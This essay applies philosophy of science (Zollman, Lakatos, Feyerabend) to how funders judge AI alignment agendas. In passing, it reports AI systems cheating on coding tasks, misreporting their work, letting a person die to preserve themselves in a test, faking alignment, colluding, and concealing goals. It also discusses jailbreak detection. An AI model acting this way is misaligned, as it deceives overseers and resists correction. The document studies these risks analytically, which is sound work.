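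2. She applies the method she currently thinks better 1,000 times. In the main simulations the true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and uses Bayes's theorem to update her opinions.
4. She again chooses whichever method now looks better. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checks whether everyone has settled on the method that really is better.

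Two numbers, α and β, represent a scientist's opinion of a method and work like imaginary past successes and failures. She expects a success rate of α / (α + β). After seeing s successes in n trials, she expects (α + s) / (α + β + n). Zollman first drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, so a single batch of 1,000 trials overwhelmed a scientist's initial opinion.

The scientists can get stuck using a worse method because nobody learns about a method that nobody uses. In Zollman's example, a scientist expects the first method to succeed 25% of the time and the second 75%. The true rates are 80% and 75%. She uses the second method, it does as well as she expected, and she never discovers that the first is better.

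An unlucky batch of results can mislead a whole community if everyone shares it. With true success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, someone who tried each method 1,000 times would see the better one come out ahead only about 51% of the time. Zollman compared a ring, in which each scientist sees the results of two neighbours, with a wheel, which links one central person to everyone else, and a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. The ring settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often. When he tried every possible network of up to six scientists, the denser ones were also less reliable on average. In a dense network, a misleading batch reaches everyone at once, and they all abandon the better method before anyone can correct the error.

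Zollman then made the scientists more stubborn by allowing larger starting values of α and β. A scientist who starts with both at 2 and then sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials lowers her estimate from 0.5 to 0.480. If she starts with both at 2,000, the same results lower it only to 0.496. When Zollman raised the maximum starting value to 1,000, the ring was still the most reliable of the three networks. At about 3,000, all three were almost equally reliable, and beyond that the order reversed. The complete network became the best by far because its members didn't abandon either method too early and shared enough data to eventually agree. In the ring, stubborn scientists saw so little evidence that they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

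Disagreement therefore helps only if it lasts long enough for people to test both methods properly and then ends. Stubbornness also helped in the model because the scientists were stubborn about different methods. If they had all favored the worse one, stubbornness would only have kept them from correcting the mistake.

In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, however, Holman and Bruner took a model like Zollman's, added a scientist who never changes her mind, and found that she stops the community from ever converging on the truth. The most useful stubborn researcher is therefore one who gives her opponents' results a little weight.

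### Peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers. Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria caused ulcers, and at about the same time others began to blame excess stomach acid. Researchers pursued both ideas until 1954, when a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Almost everyone then gave up the bacterial theory. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach in 1979. His collaborator Barry Marshall, frustrated with sceptical colleagues, drank the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacteria cause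 most ulcers.

Zollman suggested that gastroenterologists might have discovered sooner that bacteria can cause ulcers if fewer of them had read Palmer's study, or if more had been too stubborn to believe it. This is plausible, but researchers in Zollman's model are misled by chance, whereas Palmer used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Another thousand biopsies prepared in the same way would probably have misled him again. The field needed people to try a different stain as well as to keep looking. Alignment teams that disagree about everything except which benchmark to use could all be misled by that benchmark in the same way.

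### What survives of the model

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran an earlier, simpler version of Zollman's model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. It found that sparse networks help only when learning is very difficult, meaning there are few scientists, small batches of data and hardly any difference between the methods.

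With ten scientists and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time instead of 50.1%, and it disappeared once the rate reached 52.5%. At that rate, the better method would come out ahead about 86% of the time in a single comparison with 1,000 trials per method, so bad luck seldom misleads anyone for long. The ring also had little advantage in larger groups. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, scientists in the ring found the better method every time, and those in the complete network found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

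Rosenstock and colleagues never found a setting in which the complete network was the more reliable of the two, so they narrowed Zollman's result without refuting it. They also pointed out that the advice would be odd in practice, because scientists would have to share less data exactly when good data are hardest to get. They preferred other remedies, such as more stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing both theories, and stricter standards for how much evidence a field needs before accepting or rejecting one. Zollman (2025) now summarizes such research as broadly showing that network structure has no simple relationship with what people come to believe.

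The finding that held up in all the models discussed was that a community needs a period of disagreement. For alignment, this supports paying some people to work on unpopular assumptions, but gives almost no support to keeping safety results from other teams. Parts of alignment, with few people on each question and noisy results, may well be difficult enough for sparse communication networks to help in theory. Even there, a funder can get the same benefit from a team that sees all the results but is slow to abandon its assumption.

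### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Funders can get this benefit only if the agendas they support depend on different assumptions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines how far seven well-known alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. It starts from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail at once one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

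Five of the techniques are ways to supervise training. People can rate a model's answers (human feedback), or an AI system can rate them using written principles (AI feedback). In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks into parts that AI systems can do, then trains new systems on the combined results. The sixth technique, representation engineering, finds patterns in a network's activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. The seventh is Scientist AI, the proposal for systems without goals.

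The table rearranges Dung and Mai's verdicts by the condition that causes the failure.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
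| Further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Developers will not accept much cost for safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |

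The three techniques that are cheapest to use, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost identical weaknesses. A company that uses all three has added much less protection than it may think. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but they cost so much that Dung and Mai doubt private companies will pay for them, and they suggest that publicly funded projects might. (Their discussion is harder on iterated amplification than the table is, since it says that the systems working on different parts of a task may deceive people or collude.)

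Dung and Mai also recommend combining debate with representation engineering. By their verdicts, dangerous generalisation is the only condition under which both fail. But this treats the conditions one at a time. If models learned early to fake good behaviour, representation engineering would fail, and if they also colluded, so would debate. A model that deceives its developers seems more likely than most to collude with a copy of itself, so the pair may offer less protection than one would expect from the table.

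Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies mostly on careful argument rather than experiment. It shows which conditions could make a technique fail but not how likely they are, so a technique with one weakness may be riskier than one with five. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail under different conditions than training methods do. Still, six of the seven techniques depend on good behaviour generalising safely, and a funder who supported all six could easily overestimate how well the money was spread.

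### The cost of a shared assumption

The same arithmetic applies to research agendas when the field needs at least one of them to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder supports three agendas. Each agenda's core assumption has a 70% chance of being true. An agenda has a 50% chance of success if its assumption is true and none if it is false.

If all three share one assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is

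0.7 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 61%.

If they have three independent assumptions, each agenda succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the chance is

1 − 0.65³ ≈ 73%.

The gap grows as the funder adds agendas. Ten agendas with independent assumptions would have a 99% chance of at least one success, while ten that share an assumption can't exceed 70%, however good the researchers are.

An agenda with an independent assumption can be worth funding even if that assumption is fairly implausible. Suppose two of the agendas share an assumption that has a 0.7 probability of being true, and the funder is choosing a third. An agenda with an independent assumption is the better choice if that assumption's probability is above about 0.37. So a funder can reasonably support du Toit's agenda while thinking that his assumption is probably false.

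Sharing an assumption can sometimes be better, though. The average number of successes is the same in both cases, 1.05 out of three, but agendas that share an assumption tend to succeed or fail together. If a safe system needed at least two of the three to work, the chance of getting one would be 35% with a shared assumption and 28% with independent agendas.

A funder needs to know which assumptions its whole portfolio shares. If every agenda has a written list of premises, the funder can take each premise in turn and ask which agendas would still be worth supporting if it were false. If none would, that premise is a hard core for the whole portfolio, even if no team thinks of it that way. Some of these shared premises will be auxiliary assumptions. For example, three rival teams that experiment on the same small model all assume that it resembles the larger models people use.

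Researchers don't need to hedge against every shared assumption being false. Most alignment agendas assume that AI will keep improving, but if it doesn't, there will be much less danger to prevent. The assumptions to worry about are those that could be false while the danger remains. One example is Google DeepMind's assumption that capabilities won't jump suddenly. According to Dung and Mai, a jump could defeat four of the seven techniques.

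### When spreading out leaves every agenda too small

The calculation above gives every agenda the same chance of success however many there are. But a funder who adds agendas has fewer people for each, and a line of work may achieve very little until enough people have joined it. Kitcher allowed for this with a second formula, in which a method's chance of success rises slowly with the first few workers, faster once there is a critical mass, and levels off when the method has all the workers it can use. If a method can use m workers, n workers give it 3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³ of its full chance of success.

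Suppose each agenda can use 12 researchers and would then have the same 50% chance as before if its assumption is true. With independent assumptions and people divided equally, the chance of at least one success is:

| Researchers available | One agenda | Two agendas | Three agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 24 | 35% | 58% | 59% |
| 36 | 35% | 58% | 73% |

With only 12 people, the funder should put them all on one agenda, because three teams of four would accomplish so little that their independence would hardly matter. With 24, a second agenda is well worth having, but a third adds almost nothing. The argument against spreading out is therefore sound for a small field or a small funder but weakens quickly as the number of researchers grows. A small funder should also count the researchers whom others support. If 30 of them are working under the popular assumption, 12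 more will add little there but would be enough to give a neglected assumption a proper trial.

Critical mass also explains why an assumption can stay neglected even when everyone agrees that somebody ought to work on it. The first researcher to take it up leaves a productive group for one too small to make progress. Kitcher's solution was the laboratory director, who can bring a whole group along when she changes her mind. A funder can do the same by paying for a full team from the start instead of giving single grants to people who would each work alone.

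## Signs that an agenda is degenerating

Funding agendas with different assumptions helps only if somebody notices when one of them has stopped making progress. By Lakatos's definition, an agenda is degenerating if changes to its protective belt produce no new predictions, or if its new predictions keep failing. A research lead applying this definition to this year's work, unlike a historian, needs signs that are visible at the time. Lakatos described most of the signs below, but all of them also appear in healthy research.

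### What counts as a new prediction

At first, Lakatos counted a prediction as new only if it was surprising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one of his examples, Einstein's prediction that two stars would appear a different distance apart at night than during a solar eclipse, which nobody had thought to check.

Mercury's orbit was an awkward case for this definition. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. The excess is about 43 seconds of arc per century. When Einstein's theory gave the right figure more than fifty years later, physicists took this as some of the best evidence for it, even though the excess was already known.

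Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed an amendment in *Why Did Einstein's Programme Supersede Lorentz's?* (1973). He counted a fact as new for a theory if the theorist had not designed the theory to explain it. Lakatos accepted the change. By this standard, Mercury's orbit was a new fact for Einstein's theory, because he had built the theory from general principles about gravity and acceleration, and it contained no number that he could have adjusted to fit the orbit.

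The amendment doesn't fit Mercury perfectly, because Einstein did have the planet in mind. In 1913 he and Michele Besso tried an earlier version of the theory on Mercury and got 18 seconds of arc, which he later cited as one reason for dropping that version. The philosopher John Worrall suggested asking whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, regardless of what the theorist had in mind. This rule is more practical for a research lead, who can check a team's records for which data it used but not for what its members had in mind.

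Much alignment research produces methods rather than theories, and for a method, the nearest equivalent of a new prediction is a good result on a task it wasn't tuned for. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that work as alignment researchers. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a way to correct some failure in a model, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and uses the benchmark scores to improve the method over many rounds. High scores on those benchmarks prove little, because the agents were optimizing for them. Anthropic therefore tested the best methods on a held-out benchmark, in open-ended audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and found that the methods still reduced the failures.

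A held-out test is no longer new once a team has used it. Suppose a team tries 20 worthless variants of a method, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team then picks the variant that passed, it has unintentionally tuned its method on the test. The team should therefore record how many times it checked results on the test.

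### No new predictions

An agenda can produce a steady stream of papers without producing any predictions. Imagine an interpretability team that studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. Whenever someone discovers a jailbreak, the team finds activity in the network that accounts for it. After ten papers, the team has ten explanations but still can't predict which of two untried prompts will work. Lakatos complained that Marxism "lagged behind the facts" in much the same way.

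A lack of predictions is weak evidence that exploratory work is degenerating. Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of planets before Johannes Kepler used the data to work out that their orbits are elliptical. Asking Brahe for predictions would have revealed very little about the value of his measurements. A lack of predictions is stronger evidence when a team claims to have an explanation, because an explanation of ten jailbreaks should imply something about an eleventh.

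### Rescues invented after the event

Lakatos criticized Marxists for the explanations they used to rescue their theory. They explained rising living standards with a theory of imperialism, and they also explained why the revolution had begun in backward Russia and why people had later risen against socialist governments in Berlin, Budapest and Prague.

In alignment, a team might predict that a large model will hide its real goals from testers. The test finds no hidden goals, and the team replies that the model must have hidden them too well. If the test had found some, the team would have claimed a success. But the two outcomes can't both support the same claim. With C for the core assumption and E for the discovery of hidden goals,

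P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E).

A person's present confidence is the average of what their confidence would be after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose the team's confidence starts at 0.6, the team gives the test an even chance of finding hidden goals, and finding them would raise its confidence to 0.8. Then finding nothing has to lower its confidence to 0.4.

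A rescue can still be legitimate when it comes after the failure, as almost all rescues do. Le Verrier proposed Neptune after Uranus had strayed from its predicted orbit, but he also said where to look for the new planet. The team could make its explanation testable too, by deliberately training a hidden goal into another model and running its test again. If the test misses a goal that the team knows is there, "it hid too well" becomes a reasonable explanation.

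A team can also leave a result unexplained for a while, which isn't a rescue. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom contradicted itself, and Lakatos thought Bohr was right to put the contradiction in "temporary, ad hoc quarantine" and carry on.

### Claims narrowed to exclude counterexamples

Lakatos studied this habit in mathematics before he wrote about science. Leonhard Euler's rule for solids with flat faces is that the number of corners, minus edges, plus faces, equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

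One defence, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to say that a hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron. Another, which he called exception-barring, is to admit that it is a polyhedron but restrict the rule to solids without hollows or tunnels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who keeps restricting the rule may end up claiming only that it holds for every solid for which it holds. A cautious restriction can also exclude solids that obey the rule, such as a cube with a square tunnel drilled through it, which has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces.

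Suppose an alignment team says that its training makes models honest. A model then lies to a customer while playing a salesman, and the team replies that lines spoken in character aren't lies (monster-barring). Next the model misreports its own work on a long programming task, and the team restricts its claim to short conversations (exception-barring). Either reply might be fair by itself, but after five or six such replies the claim may cover little more than the conversations the team trained on.

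Narrowing a claim can also make it more honest. Engineers routinely state the conditions under which a product works, and Google DeepMind's agenda specified in advance which surprises in AI capabilities its approach could withstand. Narrowing is more worrying when the team can't explain why the claim fails outside its new limits. Mathematicians who asked why some tunnels break Euler's rule found that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 − 2g for a surface with g tunnels, provided that no face has a hole in it. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a total of 2. These results explained the counterexamples and let mathematicians predict the total for solids that nobody had counted.

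### Problems the agenda created for itself

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted a logic that would show how strongly observations support a scientific theory. To build it he had to solve smaller problems, which raised still smaller ones, and he solved enough of them for the work to look productive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos charged that Carnap had begun with scientific theories and ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos wrote that in extreme cases people try to solve "no other problems but those which one has oneself created".

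Interpretability research can easily drift from its original problem to fixing its own tools. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a network's activity into a large number of simpler features, but they have faults of their own, such as features that never switch on. A team could spend years correcting these faults and publishing good papers without learning whether the features help anyone catch a dangerous model. To check for drift, a lead can ask how solving the current problem would help with the problem that led to it, then repeat the question for each earlier problem back to the original one.

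However, difficult problems do have subproblems. ARC's networks with random weights look a little like Carnap's urns, but more like Newton's point-sized planets if ARC has a plan for moving on to trained networks. Lakatos also allowed that a programme may abandon its original problem for a more interesting one.

He may also have been too hard on Carnap. Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap, drew on his work in the early 1960s to develop a general theory of prediction that AI theorists still use. The theory covers much more than puzzles about urns, though it isn't the logic of science that Carnap wanted.

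### Key terms redefined to fit results

A team that cannot meet its goal can keep the goal's name and change its meaning. At the start of a project, "aligned" may describe a model that does what people intend even when nobody is checking. A few years later, it may describe one that refuses most harmful requests on a standard test. The team can then report truthfully that it has produced an aligned model. Lakatos called such moves "linguistic reinterpretation" and thought them unscientific because they remove a contradiction without explaining anything. The easiest check is to apply the definition from the first grant proposal to the latest results.

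But sometimes the old definition is the mistake. Prout's followers defined a pure element as whatever remained after chemists had purified a sample as far as they could. Rutherford's school changed this definition, so that a sample of chlorine could be chemically pure and still be a mixture of isotopes. The new definition implied that physical methods could separate what chemical methods could not, so it was more than a play on words to save Prout, though it might have looked like one to an outsider. Lakatos criticised the Proutians for lacking the imagination to try a centrifuge.

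### Scores that rise with general capability

Lakatos had no reason to consider this sign, since physicists' instruments don't improve their theories for them. In alignment, a safety score can rise because models in general have become more capable, with no help from safety research. Richard Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Safetywashing* (2024). Their method was roughly as follows:

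1. Run dozens of language models on a set of ordinary capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the single weighted combination of those scores that accounts for most of the differences between models. A model's value on it is its general capability score.
3. Run the same models on a safety benchmark.
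4. Calculate how closely the ranking by safety matches the ranking by capability.

Scores on many safety benchmarks turned out to correlate closely with capability. For example, a company could have scored better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, by training a larger model, and then called the result progress in safety. Ren and colleagues named this safetywashing. Other benchmarks did not fit this pattern, including a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which more capable models were generally more dangerous.

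The best way to isolate the effect of a safety method is to keep the model fixed and change only the method. Anthropic did this in its work with AI agents. It did not let the agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance on three general tests, because a model that can do very little may look safe for that reason alone. Someone who compares one generation of models with the next can't isolate the method this way, and many claims about progress in safety rely on such comparisons.

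A benchmark's correlation with capability can mislead in both directions. A model that understands instructions better may be safer to use, even if safety research didn't produce the improvement. And a benchmark isn't good merely because it is unrelated to capability, since scores assigned by coin toss would be too.

### Stagnation

All these signs concern how researchers use evidence, but some researchers can't get any. In *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Branahl (2024) argues that Lakatos's framework doesn't properly account for them. His examples come from fundamental physics, where the decisive experiments may need more energy or money than anyone has. He calls a programme stagnant if outside limits have stopped its tests, so that nobody can yet judge whether it is progressing or degenerating. A stagnant programme must meet four criteria. The table applies them to research on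 controlling AI systems more capable than any yet built, a case Branahl does not discuss.

| Branahl's criterion | Does the research meet it? |
|---|---|
| The researchers themselves see the lack of empirical progress as a problem. | Mostly. Few of them claim to have tested their ideas on the systems they worry about. |
| No rival programme is making progress on the same question. | Doubtful. Work on present models is progressing, but people disagree about whether it is the same question. |
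| Limits outside the researchers' control prevent the tests, and the problem is a genuine one. | In part. Nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist, but many theories about such systems have consequences for weaker ones. |
| The problem is too important to abandon. | Yes, if there is a reasonable chance that the danger is real. |

Branahl's second and third criteria matter most. If a rival moves ahead, he reclassifies the programme as degenerating relative to that rival. If the problem is ill-defined, so that there was never anything to explain, the programme is degenerating even without a rival. His fourth criterion is less convincing. He counts funding and the number of active researchers as evidence of a programme's value, but a fashionable agenda would have both even if it were making no progress.

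An alignment agenda whose main claim concerns superhuman systems may have a good excuse for not testing it yet, but we can still ask its proponents for smaller claims that can be checked on existing models. Copernicus's theory had a similar problem. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should seem to shift during the year, but the shift was too small for any instrument to detect until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus. In the meantime, his successors made other predictions that astronomers could check.

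Rapid progress in AI is making it harder for an agenda to excuse stagnation by saying its claims can't be tested yet. A theory about how AI systems would behave if they did alignment research was once untestable, but Anthropic now has such systems and has studied whether they try to cheat. The excuse now holds for little beyond claims about systems that could defeat every human attempt to stop them, which remain untestable because anyone who ran the test might not survive a bad result.

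A research lead can have the team write down in advance how capable a model must be before each prediction applies. If a model reaches that level and behaves well, the team would need an independent reason to raise the level, since otherwise it would only be doing so to save a failed prediction.

### The dispute over catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that training methods like today's give AI systems strange goals that nobody chose, and that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this argument is closer to theology than to science. All three founded Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute.

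Their main criticisms match two of the signs. They say Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. They also say the pair failed to foresee language models, or how easily such capable systems could be made to behave in a friendly way, and afterwards insisted their theory had fitted the facts all along.

The test for this hard core is whether the people who hold it have predicted anything that their opponents did not. Calling it unfalsifiable does not identify what is wrong with it, if anything is, because on Lakatos's account nobody can refute any hard core directly, including Newton's.

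Yudkowsky and others have a fair claim to have predicted some of the misbehaviour now seen in language models. Well before such models existed, they argued that a trained system would pursue rough substitutes for the goals its makers intended, and that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares can now point to models that cheat on programming tasks, and to several that chose to let a person die to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic had made up. Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is human rather than alien, and therefore supports the opposite theory, that models have human drives. But people have lied, cheated, killed and admired Hitler, so it's hard to think of misconduct that this theory would rule out. Barnett and colleagues also don't show that anyone used it to predict these cases beforehand.

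*Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a line-by-line reply by a writer who signs as S.K., offers a better candidate for an alien drive. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it online. This behaviour is odd, but S.K. chose it as an example only after it had appeared. If the dispute is to be about alien and human drives, both sides need to say which behaviours would count as alien and which as human before the next model comes out.

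Yudkowsky's record on the speed of AI progress is mixed. Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an unsigned summary, lists an early forecast of a technological singularity by 2021 among his errors. It lists a disagreement with Paul Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 among his successes. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, Christiano gave it 8%, and it happened. Yudkowsky made the prediction in advance, but he considered the result only about twice as likely as Christiano did, and it concerned mathematics, not whether AI would turn on people.

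The strongest evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view is that millions of people use AI every day, in situations unlike anything in training, and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. S.K. replies that no current model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since companies train chatbots to seem friendly.

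These points are reasonable, but if harmful behaviour raises someone's confidence in the theory, harmless behaviour has to lower it, though perhaps only slightly, because a friendly model and a scheming one would both usually be polite.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that companies make AI safer by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. They cite how much more controllable models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Ren and colleagues warned about this kind of comparison between generations. A model can't follow an instruction it doesn't understand, and GPT-1 understood very little. Events since Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay don't settle the matter either. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which pessimists can take as evidence that the problem is growing with capability and optimists as evidence that the company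 noticed it in time.

The central disagreement is whether fixes will keep working. Yudkowsky and Soares believe there is a gap between systems too weak to kill everyone and systems strong enough to succeed, and that people can test their ideas only on the weaker ones. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control only in some circumstances and people can learn from the failures. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. S.K. answers with a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a company goes through several such generations and the dangerous one conceals its goals.

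This is partly testable. If the optimists are right, a safety method that works on one generation of models should usually work on the next, including in tests where researchers have planted a hidden goal. Anthropic's methods carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, which is modest evidence for the optimists. But neither side can test what happens beyond the gap, so the pessimists' claim about it and the optimists' claim that iteration will still work there are both stagnant rather than degenerating.

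This doesn't make the two policies equally sensible. S.K. points out that a 20% chance of extinction would be reason enough not to build the system. Barnett and colleagues make a good case that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain of disaster, but that doesn't show the risk is small.

### How unreliable the appraisals are

In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that attempts to explain IQ differences between groups by environment were a degenerating programme. The rival programme, which relied on heredity, seemed to be ahead. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that people in many countries were scoring far higher than their parents or grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. Lakatos's method for judging programmes had pointed to the wrong one, even though he had helped to apply it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode something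 of an "own goal".

Experts also disagree about research that is much easier to judge than a whole programme. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the final set of 92 pairs included only labels they were strongly confident in. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels only 77% of the time. Agreement would probably be lower on pairs not selected for confidence.

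The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with only 92 pairs. The conditions may have been too hard for people and models alike. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model did too little reasoning to form a considered opinion.

Judgements that match those of experts can also be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of research ideas often reverse after someone carries the ideas out. It therefore tests judgement against recorded outcomes, using choices that AI agents faced midway through long tasks. Training a model to judge those choices better and letting it advise another agent raised that agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. Judgement can evidently improve when people track outcomes, but few funders do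 this for the proposals they reject.

Suppose that one in four of the agendas a funder supports is degenerating, and that a reviewer classifies 77% of agendas correctly, whether they are degenerating or healthy. Out of 100 agendas, the reviewer would flag about 19 degenerating ones and 17 healthy ones, so nearly half of the flagged agendas would deserve to continue. If the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, two-thirds of the flagged agendas would deserve to continue.

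## Deciding whether to continue, revise or abandon an agenda

Reviews are worth paying for only if the funder sometimes acts on them, but a funder who closes every agenda that reviewers flag will close many healthy ones. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a close friend of Lakatos, thought a problem of this kind was fatal to Lakatos's whole scheme.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Feyerabend asked what should happen once scientists agree that a research programme is degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument as a dilemma. If scientists must leave such a programme and funding agencies must stop supporting it, some programmes will end that would have recovered, as Prout's did. Lakatos could hardly accept this, since he had complained that Popper's rules would have outlawed some of the best science in history. But if scientists may carry on as before, it makes no difference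 whether a programme is degenerating.

In a 1971 reply reprinted in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos accused Feyerabend and Kuhn of confusing appraisal with advice. He said his standards were for judging how a programme was doing, not for deciding what to do about it. In his view, a scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it "and even after", but must not deny its poor public record. He saw nothing irrational in playing a risky game as long as the players don't deceive themselves about the risk.

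This is good guidance for an individual researcher, and close to what Fleisher says about endorsing a theory without believing it. It helps a funder less, because a researcher who is honest about the risks of a programme still needs someone to pay for it. Lakatos addressed funding in the same note. He wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme, because the papers will mostly contain solemn restatements and verbal adjustments. He added, "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." In a footnote, he conceded that such decisions will be controversial. He compared them to a jury's verdict under a judge's direction, and thought there had to be a way to appeal.

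Lakatos did give advice, then, so he faces the first half of the dilemma again. A scientist with no salary and no journal has little freedom to continue. His advice to editors also undermines his demand for an honest public record, since outsiders can't inspect what journals won't print. In alignment, where companies already publish only part of their work, reports of failure are among the most useful things an agenda can produce.

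Urbach concluded against environmental explanations of IQ differences. A foundation that accepted his conclusion and followed the 1971 note's advice to foundations would have stopped funding the environmental programme years before Flynn's results put it ahead. Those results didn't settle the cause of every difference between groups, but they showed that environments can produce very large ones.

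Lakatos planned a full reply to Feyerabend but died in 1974 without writing it. According to the encyclopedia, his surviving letters contain threats to demolish Feyerabend but no counterargument. Alan Musgrave, who had edited a collection with Lakatos, tried to supply an answer in *Method or Madness?* (1976). He broke with Lakatos by arguing that a methodology should advise scientists as well as appraise their work. *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), a short reply to him in a philosophy journal, attacked the premises of that argument but also doubted that methodologies should give no advice at all. Musgrave co-wrote the encyclopedia entry, which still calls the dilemma "very much, an open problem".

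The dilemma is less severe for a funder than for a philosopher who wants one verdict that everyone must follow. In Kitcher's example, chemists do best as a group when most of them work on the better theory and some stay with the other. A funder can likewise move most of its money away from a degenerating agenda without moving all of it. It still has to decide how much to move and when, a decision three organisations have recently faced.

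### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Many interpretability researchers hoped that the features sparse autoencoders find in a network's activity were the concepts the network itself uses. In 2024, scaling the technique to larger models was one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check sparse autoencoders' features against, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the method indirectly in 2025. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would ever help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, the method should already make some practical task easier. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 new ones, some with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also made some harmless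 prompts look dangerous, for instance by asking the model only to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

Smith and colleagues compared a detector that used only a few features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity at one layer. They expected the detector to beat the probe on unfamiliar prompts because it would pick out the concepts that mattered and ignore accidental clues in the training data.

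The feature-based detectors were less reliable than the linear probe at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single feature could not fit even the training prompts. A detector that used about 20 features fitted them and coped with new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.

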